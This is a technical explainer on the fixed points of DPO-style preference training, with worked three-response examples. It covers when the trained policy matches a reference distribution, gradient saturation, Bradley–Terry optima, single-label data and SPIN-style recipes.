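# Fixed points of DPO-style preference training: when the trained policy matches a reference distribution

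## The loss, the distributions it involves and what a fixed point is

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring the change in each against a frozen copy of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's preferences and then train the language model to earn a high reward. DPO spread quickly, and Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B all used it or a variant, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

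Several methods related to DPO take the chosen responses from a fixed collection written by people or a stronger model, and the rejected responses from the model being trained. The trained model sometimes ends up with the same distribution of responses as the collection, depending on where training stops and why it stops there.

### Language models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model generates a response y to a prompt x one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The resulting distribution over all possible responses, π(y|x), is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The formulas below concern a single prompt, so they omit x.

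Let p be the data distribution, the one from which the given responses come. Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step after pre-training, is maximum likelihood on those responses: it minimises −E[log π(y)] with y drawn from p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π is from p:

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / π(y) ), summed over all responses y.

KL(p‖π) is zero when p and π are equal and positive otherwise. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, minimising the fine-tuning loss also minimises KL(p‖π), because the loss equals KL(p‖π) plus the entropy of p, which training cannot change. If p is realizable, meaning some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it exactly, the minimum is at π = p. Supervised fine-tuning with unlimited data therefore has this match built into its objective, whereas DPO does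 not.

The running example has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data distribution is p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the starting model is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so the model produces A too rarely, B at the right rate and C too often. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence between the two is 0.275. Supervised fine-tuning would lower its loss from 1.305 to 1.030, the entropy of p, and stop when the model matches p.

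### The DPO loss and its gradient

RLHF maximises the expected reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the reference policy, the frozen copy of the model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known result that, at the optimum of this objective, the reward of a response equals β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which one response beats another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. The constant cancels in r₁ − r₂, which leaves a loss that trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

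Call s(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) the score of a response. For a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the margin is m = s(y_w) − s(y_l), and the DPO loss is

L = −E[ log σ(m) ].

The derivative of log σ(m) with respect to m is σ(−m), and π_ref does not depend on the parameters, so the gradient is

∇L = −β E[ σ(−m) ( ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) ) ].

A step against this gradient makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. Each pair's contribution is weighted by σ(−m), where m is the margin. At the start, π = π_ref, so every score is zero and every pair has weight 1/2. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4, and about 0.0003 at 8. A pair that the scores rank in the wrong order, with a margin of −2, has weight 0.88. The weight declines continuously as the margin grows, with slope −σ(m)σ(−m), as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives. *LSC-DPO* (2026) treats the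 weight as a learning signal and proposes a rule for regulating it during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight can make the language model degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does not change if the probabilities of the winner and the loser both halve. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall in DPO runs, with the loser's falling further, and that the freed probability may go to responses outside the dataset. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that π is approaching p.

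### Which distribution is the reference?

The word "reference" has two unrelated meanings in the literature. The reference policy π_ref is the frozen model in the denominator of the score. Reference outputs are the given responses, which are drawn from p. Neither has to be related to q, the distribution of the losing responses in the pairs.

Recipes differ in how they choose the winning and losing responses. Rafailov and colleagues generate both responses with one fine-tuned model and ask people to pick a winner. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), in which the dataset's response always wins and the model's own response always loses. Lambert reports that the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained on pairs in which a strong model wrote every winner and a weak model wrote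 every loser.

| Recipe | Winner comes from | Loser comes from | π_ref | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | fine-tuned model | the same model | the same model | judged |
| SPIN | fine-tuning dataset | current model | frozen copy of the current model | provenance |
| Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 0.6B | frozen copy of the model in training | provenance |

The last column matters most for whether the trained policy matches the reference distribution. A judged label means that a person or a model compared both responses and preferred one. A provenance label marks the reference output as the winner because of where it came from, even if it is the worse of the two.

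Provenance labels still carry information, because the same response can win in one pair and lose in another. In the example, suppose winners come from p and losers from the starting model. The probability of drawing A from the data and C from the model is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A therefore wins 86% of its pairs with C, though nobody has compared the two. If the model matched the data, each order would have probability 0.1 and A would win half the time. A judge who considers A better would keep choosing A regardless of the model's distribution.

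### Why a gradient vanishes

Consider all the pairs in which A meets B, and suppose A wins a share w of them. Let m be the score of A minus the score of B. The pairs that A wins contribute −wσ(−m) to the slope of the loss in m, and the pairs that B wins contribute (1 − w)σ(m). Together they give

σ(m) − w.

If A wins three quarters of the time, the slope is zero at m = log 3, about 1.1. The loss on each individual pair still has a nonzero slope there, but these slopes cancel, so the scores fit the labels on average. With more than two responses, if the model can set each probability separately, the slope is zero when each response's total wins across all its opponents match the total predicted by the scores.

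A policy can reach such a fit whether or not it matches p. Suppose a judge labels every pair by tossing a coin. Then w = 1/2 for every pair, the fitting scores are all zero, and the starting model (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) already minimises the loss, whatever p is. Now suppose the labels record provenance and the policy, π_ref and q all equal p. Again w = 1/2 for every pair and training leaves the policy unchanged, but here the policy matches p. Which case applies to a given method depends on the labels, q and π_ref.

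If A always wins, w = 1 and the slope is −σ(−m), which is never zero. The loss has no minimum at any finite margin. It saturates: the margin keeps growing while the gradient shrinks until training stops for practical reasons, a situation that a fixed dataset with one label per pair easily produces. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models the stop with a tolerance τ, which lumps together gradient noise, the decay of the learning rate and the length of the run. Write Δ for the margin divided by β, the plain difference of log-ratios. The gradient in Δ has size βσ(−βΔ), which is β/2 at the start. If β is at most 2τ, training never gets going. Above that, it stops at

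Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1),

which peaks near β = 4.6τ and then declines. Kruzhilov's experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model show roughly this shape. At a fixed learning rate, the KL divergence from the reference policy ended at 0.83 per token for β = 0.002 but at only 0.54 for β = 0.01, and at the smallest values of β the model barely moved. The usual rule that a smaller β lets the policy move further holds for labels that the scores can fit. In a saturated run of finite length it can fail, and the place where the policy comes to rest reflects the optimiser's settings more than the data distribution.

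Training can also stop because the model class allows no change that would improve the model. Suppose the model in the example has one parameter, which raises or lowers the probability of B and leaves A and C in their starting ratio of 2 to 5. With winners from p and losers from the starting model, B wins exactly as often as it loses, so the gradient is zero at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The error is entirely in the ratio of A to C, which the parameter can't change. Supervised fine-tuning would be stuck at the same point.

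Real language models have far fewer parameters than possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express, and that the result depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. In the paper's example, a best, a middling and a worst response start out equally likely, and the model has a single parameter. Increasing it makes the middling response more likely but the best one less likely. If most of the data compares the middling response with the worst, DPO increases the parameter to fit those pairs, and the average reward drops below its starting value, even with unlimited and correctly generated preference data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the policy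 class does not contain the optimal policy, DPO can settle on a policy that does worse on the RLHF objective than the best one in the class, and that drawing fresh pairs from the current model does not always help.

Saturated, fitted and constrained runs can all show the same flat loss curve in a training log. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference policy differed several-fold. The pair weights σ(−m) give some indication of which case applies, since they are close to zero on nearly every pair in a saturated run, whereas many pairs keep substantial weights in a fitted or constrained model.

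### Stationary points, fixed points and stability

A stationary point is a policy at which the expected gradient of a single loss is zero, with q and π_ref held constant. SPIN and several other methods change both over repeated rounds. Each round samples from the current model, trains on the resulting pairs, and replaces the reference policy with the newly trained model. A round is then a map T that turns the policy π_t into π_(t+1) = T(π_t), and a fixed point is a policy that a full round leaves unchanged, T(π) = π. A round can end exactly at a stationary point of its own loss without reaching a fixed point, because the new samples and new π_ref in the next round can change the policy further.

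A fixed point is stable if the rounds return to it after a small disturbance. A map on a single number shows what can happen:

x → 0.5 + c(x − 0.5).

The number 0.5 is a fixed point for every c, and each step multiplies the distance from it by c. With c = 0.5, a start at 0.2 leads to 0.35, 0.425 and 0.4625, which approach 0.5. With c = −1.5, a start at 0.4 leads to 0.65, 0.275 and 0.8375. Each step overshoots 0.5 by more than the last, so the process never settles. With c = 1, every number is a fixed point, and a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks. For a smooth map, the slope at the fixed point takes the place of c, and a slope between −1 and 1 guarantees stability. For a policy with many probabilities, the slope becomes a matrix, and stability is guaranteed if all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1.

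Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, used this distinction to study models retrained by maximum likelihood on a mix of real data and their own samples, with λ samples per real example. They proved that, without sampling error, the best maximum-likelihood model is a fixed point for every positive λ. They proved stability separately, assuming that the first model is close enough to the data and that the share of real data is large enough.

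In the three-response example, a model that can represent any distribution would move in each round to (p + λπ_t)/(1 + λ). This is the number map with c = λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the probability of A goes from 0.2 to 0.35 to 0.425, as above. Without real data, c is 1 and nothing pulls the model back towards p, so sampling error accumulates from round to round. For a Gaussian model that retrains only on finite samples of its own output, Bertrand and colleagues proved that the spread shrinks to zero, and that it shrinks more slowly when the samples are larger.

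## DPO on a fixed set of judged pairs

Standard DPO trains the policy in a single round on judged pairs. The resulting policy depends heavily on how many labels each pair has. With unlimited labels, the loss usually has a definite optimum, but it rarely matches p. Most real datasets have only one label per pair, and in that case there is often no optimum.

### The optimum under Bradley–Terry preferences

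Let w(y, y′) be the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. Under the Bradley–Terry model, w(y, y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Equivalently, each response y has a weight e^(r(y)), and the judge prefers it with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the two responses' weights.

The slope of the loss for one pair, σ(m) − w, then vanishes when m equals the difference in rewards. If the scores equal the rewards up to a shared constant, the slope vanishes for every pair at once. Setting β log(π/π_ref) equal to r plus a constant and solving for π gives

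π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. The same policy maximises the RLHF objective with reward r. Gopalan and colleagues show that the agreement carries over to a model with limited parameters if its scores can express r exactly.

Nobody observes r or Z directly. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, eliminate both by taking the ratio of two responses:

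π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × [w(y, y′)/w(y′, y)]^(1/β).

The policy's odds between two responses are the reference odds times the 1/β power of the preference odds. The odds for all pairs determine the whole distribution.

In the running example, suppose the judge's weights for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 1. A then beats B two times in three, B beats C equally often, and A beats C four times in five.

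| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (π_ref) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 0.000002 |

At β = 0.1, a common setting, the optimum is almost deterministic even though the judge is far from unanimous. B's probability falls nearly to zero, although B wins most of its comparisons with C, because A gains so much more.

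### When the optimum equals a chosen distribution

Which judge would lead DPO to a given target distribution t? Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( t(y)/π_ref(y) ) + constant.

Training reaches the target t only if the judge favours each response according to how far the starting model under-produces it relative to t, and the strength of that preference fits β. For t = p the ratios t/π_ref are 2.5, 1 and 0.4. The judge with weights 4, 2 and 1 happens to meet the condition at β = log 2/log 2.5, about 0.76, because the ratios and the weights each fall by a constant factor from one response to the next. With weights 3, 2 and 1 no β works, because the odds of A to B require β = 0.44 and those of B to C require 0.76. With n responses, a single β must match n − 1 independent odds.

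A judge of quality would satisfy this condition only by chance, because the condition depends on the starting model. With a different starting model, the same judge would lead to a different policy. If the starting model already matched p, training would leave it unchanged only if the judge were indifferent between all the responses.

When π_ref is uniform and β = 1, π*(y) is proportional to e^(r(y)), so the policy samples responses in proportion to their Bradley–Terry weights, with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 in the example. If the weights were p, so that the judge preferred A to C with probability 0.5/0.7, the optimum would be p. A language model's π_ref is never close to uniform over strings, so this case mainly shows how strict a condition the judge's preferences must meet for the policy to match p. Provenance labels can meet such a condition without a judge, because the two sampling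 distributions determine the preference odds.

### Preferences that do not fit the model

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of three comparisons in a circle, A against B, B against C and C against A, must add up to zero. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how badly preferences violate the model by averaging the squared deviation from zero over triples. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 90% of the time. A judge who picks A over C only 75% of the time still ranks the three consistently, but no rewards reproduce all three percentages. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network does not help, because the model still describes each comparison as a difference of two scores.

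Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, suggest how common violations might be. They took 7,497 prompts with four responses each from the HelpSteer dataset, where annotators had rated responses on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, and compared each pair on one attribute drawn at random. In 4,924 cases the preferences were strongly transitive, meaning that a response beats a lower-ranked rival at least as reliably as it beats anything ranked between them. Bradley–Terry preferences always have this property, so about a third of the cases cannot fit the model. Drawing a new attribute for every pair causes some of these violations, and a single annotator judging overall quality might be more consistent.

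For an arbitrary judge, suppose both responses in a pair come independently from a sampling distribution μ. Chen and colleagues derive the first-order condition, which in the present notation requires for every response y that

Σ μ(y′) [ w(y, y′) − σ(s(y) − s(y′)) ] = 0, summed over all opponents y′.

The average win rate of y against its opponents in the data must equal the average that the scores predict. The predictions for individual pairs may be wrong as long as the errors cancel. Training pushes towards this balance. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a gradient step raises the probability of a response that wins more often than predicted and lowers the probability of one that wins less often, provided the updates for other responses do not interfere.

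If μ gives every response a positive probability, the loss is strictly convex in the scores, apart from a constant added to all of them, which does not affect the policy, so at most one policy is optimal. Without full coverage, there are many. Suppose the dataset contains only A and B, with the judge and π_ref as before and β = 1. The loss fixes the odds of A to B at 4 to 3 but does not constrain the probability of C, so (0.29, 0.21, 0.50) and (0.004, 0.003, 0.993) fit the data equally well. Kim, Bai and colleagues prove more generally that an optimal policy stays optimal if the probabilities of the covered responses all shrink by a common factor and the freed probability is divided in any way among responses outside the data.

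An optimum exists if μ covers every response and every w lies strictly between 0 and 1. Convexity alone does not guarantee one. If some group of responses never loses to a response outside the group, raising the scores of the whole group lowers the loss indefinitely. Chen and colleagues state that convexity guarantees an optimum for every preference matrix, but their proof establishes only that there is at most one.

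The optimum depends on μ unless the preferences are Bradley–Terry, in which case every bracket in the first-order condition is zero whatever its weight. For example, a cyclic judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.75. Under uniform sampling every response wins half its comparisons, so the optimal scores are all equal and the policy stays at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If the same judge compares the same number of pairs drawn from the starting model, C is the most frequent opponent. B usually beats C and A usually loses to it, so the optimal policy at β = 1 becomes (0.16, 0.40, 0.44).

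Chen and colleagues prove that only Bradley–Terry preferences give optimal scores that don't depend on μ. When μ is concentrated on two responses, the optimal scores must reproduce the judge's preference between them. A single set of scores that is optimal for every μ must therefore reproduce the preference for every pair, which is the definition of a Bradley–Terry model. They also find that when the scores are already well separated, shifting μ slightly towards uniform sampling, or towards the lowest-scored response, narrows a weighted average of the score gaps.

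### How fast training approaches the optimum

Even under Bradley–Terry, the choice of pairs affects the speed of training. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) prove convergence rates for a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for each response. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, training starts at π_ref, gradients are computed exactly from the true preference probabilities, and the learning rate is 1/(β²n) for n responses. They measure error as the largest gap, over all pairs, between the true reward difference and the margin.

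| Sampler | Bound on the error after T steps | Steps until the bound is below one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 27 |
| Mixed, using the true rewards | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 5 |
| Mixed, using the current scores | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 5 |

Uniform sampling is slower because the sigmoid flattens as the reward difference grows. Its slope is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.20 for a reward difference of 1, so the same error produces a weaker correction in the pair with the larger difference. The mixed samplers draw some pairs uniformly and others with one response biased towards high rewards and the other towards low rewards. Pairs with large reward differences then occur more often, by just enough to offset their weaker corrections. All errors shrink at nearly the same rate, and the chosen learning rate cancels them up to a term proportional to the square of the error. Shi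 and colleagues also construct a three-response case in which uniform sampling cannot reduce the error by more than a constant factor per step.

The true rewards are unknown in practice, so the last row of the table uses the current scores instead. With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers reduce the root-mean-square error to at most 14 times the noise scale, if that scale is below 1/576. To achieve this, the sampler based on current scores must also discard some pairs with very large margins. An adaptation to real language models beat ordinary DPO by more than 7.4% on the Safe-RLHF dataset and by 5.4% on Iterative-Prompt. The rates don't transfer to such models, because their responses share parameters and the number of labels is finite.

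### One label per pair

If a dataset has two responses, A and B, which π_ref makes equally likely, and a hundred people prefer A by 90 to 10, the slope of the loss is zero at m = log 9, about 2.2. At β = 1 the policy then produces A 90% of the time, matching the share of votes. At β = 0.5 it produces A 98.8% of the time, and at β = 0.1 the odds of A over B are 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion to one. All three policies fit the labels equally well.

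If A wins 100 to 0, the loss flattens as the margin m grows. If training increases m at a rate equal to the size of the loss's slope, σ(−m), going from a margin of 0 to m takes time m + e^m − 1. When m is large, each further unit of margin therefore takes almost three times as long as the one before.

| Margin | Time to reach it | Remaining slope | Probability of A at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.12 | 0.881 |
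| 4 | 58 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 2,988 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

However long the run, the policy keeps moving, ever more slowly, towards a state in which B never occurs.

When a pair has only one label, the observed preference is 100 to 0, whatever the true preference is. If the true preference is 90 to 10, training increases the margin without limit on about nine datasets in ten and decreases it without limit on the rest. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If no response occurs in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, relative to π_ref, goes to infinity for every β. A larger β only slows this. They argue that real datasets are close to this case because most pairs have only one or a few labels and the models have billions of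 parameters.

The loss also barely constrains the limiting policy. In this setting, a policy minimises the loss if the probability of every losing response goes to zero and every winning response keeps some positive probability, however small. Nearly all of the probability can therefore end up on responses that are not in the dataset. As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues propose training a separate reward model and then fitting the margin to its reward differences with a squared loss, which gives each pair a finite target. If the data cover all responses, the policy that minimises this loss is the RLHF optimum for that reward model.

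### Why the chosen response can become less likely

In practice, the winning response often loses probability during training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a typical pattern in which the winner's log-probability rises slowly at first and then declines, while the loser's falls throughout.

By contrast, when a tabular policy is trained on a single pair, a small step always makes the winner more likely, because it raises the winner's logit (its log-probability before normalisation) and lowers the loser's by the same amount. But in a language model, responses consist of tokens and share parameters. Fisch and colleagues study the simplest model with this feature, a "bag of words" that draws each token independently. Suppose it has three equally likely tokens, "yes", "no" and "please", and the judge prefers "yes please" to "no please". The token "please" cancels out of the margin,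 so training raises the logit of "yes" by some amount a, lowers that of "no" by a, and leaves that of "please" unchanged.

| a | "yes please" (winner) | "no please" (loser) | "yes yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.442 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.751 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 |

The winner's probability rises at first and then falls, as in the plot, while the margin keeps growing. The probability goes to "yes yes", which nobody has judged. Fisch and colleagues prove that probability in such a model moves from the winner towards strings made up only of the tokens that most distinguish the winner from the loser. The effect is stronger when the two responses are similar.

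A similar effect occurs across prompts and pairs in real language models. When Kim, Bai and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the results were as expected. The winner became more likely, the loser became less likely, and most other responses barely changed, though one similar in meaning to the winner also became more likely. But after one step on a whole dataset, many winners had become less likely. The researchers attribute this partly to similarity in meaning between responses, which lets the update for one pair change the probabilities in another.

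*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the architecture. It shows that the DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective and also from one that penalises departures from π_ref only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as any inside it, which is likely when the dataset holds two responses per prompt, every optimum of the second objective reduces each response in the dataset, winners included, to at most 1/e of its reference probability, about 37%. The factor is 1/e because a response with ratio t = π/π_ref contributes t log t to the KL penalty, and t log t is lowest at t = 1/e. The result shows that the loss allows such a decline, but doesn't establish that gradient descent starting from π_ref will end there. Pipano and colleagues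 replace t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, and report less decline with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

### Whether DPO and RLHF share an optimum

A falling loss is compatible with another kind of failure, in which the model keeps producing the worse response more often than the better one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if, for every pair in the data,

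log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) > −( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )/β.

The condition requires the winner to be more likely than the loser at the RLHF optimum, so it fails when the starting model makes the loser much too likely relative to the winner. Suppose the judge prefers A to C 60% of the time and β = 1. If the starting odds of A to C are 0.4, the odds at the RLHF optimum are 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, so the model still produces C more often. Yang and colleagues call the range between the starting odds and even odds the undesirable solution space. A policy in this range has higher odds of A to C than π_ref, and therefore a lower loss on a pair labelled for A, but it still produces C more often than A.

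The claim that DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives needs qualifying. The derivation of π* does not require the winner to be more likely than the loser. With unlimited labels from a Bradley–Terry judge, the DPO loss in this example is lowest at odds of 0.6, the same odds RLHF reaches. Both methods therefore arrive at the same policy, which ranks A and C the wrong way round. They differ when each pair has only one label, because DPO then keeps raising the odds, whereas RLHF with a bounded reward model stops at a finite value.

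Yang and colleagues also argue that a policy can get stuck in this region because the gradient weakens as the odds approach even. The severity depends on the starting model. When the two responses become equally likely, the weight on the pair is σ(β log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))), or 0.29 in the example, which is ample for further progress. The initial gap in log-probability can be far larger for long responses, since their log-probabilities are sums over many tokens. At β = 0.1, an initial gap of 20 leaves a weight of 0.12 at even odds, and a gap of 80 leaves 0.0003. Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a term to the RLHF objective that favours policies that make the winner the more likely response.

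## One round of training with data outputs chosen and model samples rejected

Suppose the winner of each pair is drawn from p and the loser independently from q, and the labels record which distribution each output came from. One round of DPO on such pairs can end exactly at p only for the right combination of q and β.

### A pair as a classification problem

Take two different responses, a and b, and consider all the pairs that contain both. A pair in which a wins has probability p(a)q(b), and one in which b wins has probability p(b)q(a). The share that a wins is therefore

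w(a, b) = p(a)q(b) / [ p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a) ],

and the log-odds of a winning are

log[ p(a)q(b) / (p(b)q(a)) ] = log( p(a)/q(a) ) − log( p(b)/q(b) ).

Predicting the winner means guessing which of two shuffled responses came from the data, and no classifier can do better than these log-odds.

The slope of the loss for the pair is again proportional to σ(m) − w, so it vanishes when the margin s(a) − s(b) equals the log-odds. The log-odds are already a difference between one number for a and one for b. Setting s(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)) plus a constant therefore makes the slope vanish for every pair at once. Pairs of identical responses have a margin of zero under any policy and contribute nothing. Substituting s = β log(π/π_ref) and solving for π gives

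π*(y) = π_ref(y) ( p(y)/q(y) )^(1/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The labels look like those of a Bradley–Terry judge with reward log(p/q), who prefers whatever is more common in the data than among the losers, good or bad.

Statisticians often estimate the ratio of two densities this way, by training a logistic classifier to tell samples of one from samples of the other. Kim, Bae and colleagues treat DPO as a ratio estimator and derive alternatives from other standard estimators, such as least-squares importance fitting. They prove that all of these alternatives share DPO's optimum if the model has enough capacity. Replacing the logistic loss with one of them would not change which q and β lead to p, but it would change the weight of each pair, and so the result of a run that falls short of the optimum. Two methods covered later, SPACE and DDO, classify single responses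 instead of pairs.

### The losers that lead to the data distribution

The optimum equals p only if (p/q)^(1/β) is proportional to p/π_ref. Solving for q, with ∝ meaning "proportional to", gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β.

At β = 1 the factor p drops out and q is π_ref. The losers are then samples from the model as it stood at the start of the round, so a developer can draw them without knowing p. The SPIN paper (Chen et al.) proves the formula for the optimum with q = π_ref at any β. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) proves it for general q and notes that β = 1 with losers from the reference policy makes the optimum equal to the chosen distribution.

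For any other β, the required q depends on p. When β < 1, q is a geometric interpolation between p and π_ref. When β > 1, q lies beyond π_ref and puts even more probability than π_ref does on the responses that the model already over-produces. The table shows the running example, with the probabilities in each distribution given in the order A, B, C.

| β | Optimum when losers come from π_ref | KL(p‖π) at that optimum | Losers that would lead to p |
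|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.34, 0.32, 0.34) | 0.07 | (0.05, 0.18, 0.77) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0 | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) |
| 0.5 | (0.77, 0.18, 0.05) | 0.21 | (0.34, 0.32, 0.34) |
| 0.1 | (0.9998, 0.0002, 0.00000003) | 5.08 | (0.47, 0.31, 0.22) |

At β = 0.1, the right rejected responses are almost indistinguishable from the data. A developer could approximate them by drawing 90% from p and 10% from the model, which would lead to (0.47, 0.38, 0.16). But this requires several data responses per prompt, and most datasets have only one.

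Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected responses often matters little, because performance hardly changed when they varied those responses and kept the chosen ones fixed. The match with p is more sensitive to the rejected responses. At β = 1, drawing them uniformly from A, B and C instead of from π_ref would move the optimum from p to (0.34, 0.31, 0.34).

### Why a small β overshoots

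The labels determine the margins, whatever β is. When the losers are sampled from π_ref, A beats C at odds of 6.25 to 1. At β = 1, the policy's odds of A to C also grow by a factor of 6.25, from 0.4 to 2.5, which matches the odds in the data. Because the score is β times the change in log-probability, the same margin at β = 0.1 requires ten times the change in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 6.25^10, or about 91 million.

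The same can be read from the logarithm of the optimum:

log π* = log π_ref + (1/β)( log p − log π_ref ) + constant.

On a log scale, the round moves the model 1/β of the way from π_ref to p, which is half the distance at β = 2 and twice the distance at β = 0.5. B's starting probability of 0.30 already matched p, but at β = 0.5 it drops to 0.18 because A takes so much of the probability. When β is below about 0.46, the optimum in this example is farther from p, measured by KL(p‖π), than the starting model was.

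Pan and colleagues show that π* also minimises KL(π‖p) − KL(π‖q) + β KL(π‖π_ref). With q = π_ref this simplifies to

KL(π‖p) + (β − 1) KL(π‖π_ref).

When β = 1, the objective measures only the policy's distance from p. A larger β adds a penalty for moving away from π_ref. A smaller β makes the second term negative, so the objective keeps improving as the policy moves away from π_ref, even past p. In RLHF, developers can choose β freely to trade reward against drift. Here the reward is a log-ratio of probabilities, so its scale is already fixed, and only β = 1 matches it.

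A run with a small β can still finish near p if it stops early. In the example, gradient descent on a tabular policy follows a path that goes through p for every β up to 1. This happens because the example's numbers are symmetric, and with other distributions the path would generally miss p. At β = 0.1, the gradient still has 88% of its initial size when the policy reaches p, so you couldn't tell from the training log where to stop.

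In the first round of the SPIN experiments, Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues written by OpenAI models. They sampled the model's responses to 50,000 of the prompts and trained on the resulting pairs for two epochs, or passes over the data. The average score on six benchmarks rose by 2.66 percentage points, with a gain of more than 10 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8k. The average gain was comparable to that from DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. Further epochs in the same round added little, but repeating the round with fresh samples produced larger gains. Benchmark scores cannot show whether the policy approached p or went past it.

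### What happens when the conditions fail

The derivation assumes that p, q and π_ref have the same support, meaning they give positive probability to the same responses. It also assumes independent draws, a realizable optimum, exact minimisation and unlimited data.

Different supports distort the trained policy most when the data contain a response that the model never samples. Suppose the developer samples with a cutoff that removes the least likely outputs, as top-p sampling does for tokens, and the cutoff removes A. The losers then come from (0, 0.375, 0.625), while half of the winners are still A. A wins every pair against B or C, so its score grows without limit and the policy tends to (1, 0, 0) at every β, including β = 1, even though A makes up only half of the data.

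In principle, the optimum is not distorted when the model samples a response only rarely. With q = π_ref and β = 1, the response's small probability appears once in the numerator of the optimum and once in the denominator, and cancels. But the labels reflect this only if the response appears among the rejected samples. If the model produces it once in a million samples, a hundred thousand samples for that prompt have only about a 10% chance of including it. Until it is sampled, the response is never rejected, just as if a cutoff had removed it.

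If π_ref gives a response exactly zero probability, the formula becomes zero times infinity. Kim, Bai and colleagues state that an optimal DPO policy keeps such a response at zero. If so, the policy cannot match data that contain the response. A language model's softmax avoids exact zeros, so rare responses matter more in practice.

The reverse gap, where the model samples a response that the data never contain, does less harm. Such a response is rejected in every pair that includes it, so its probability tends to zero, which is its probability under p. The loss then has no exact minimum, but at β = 1 the policy still tends to p.

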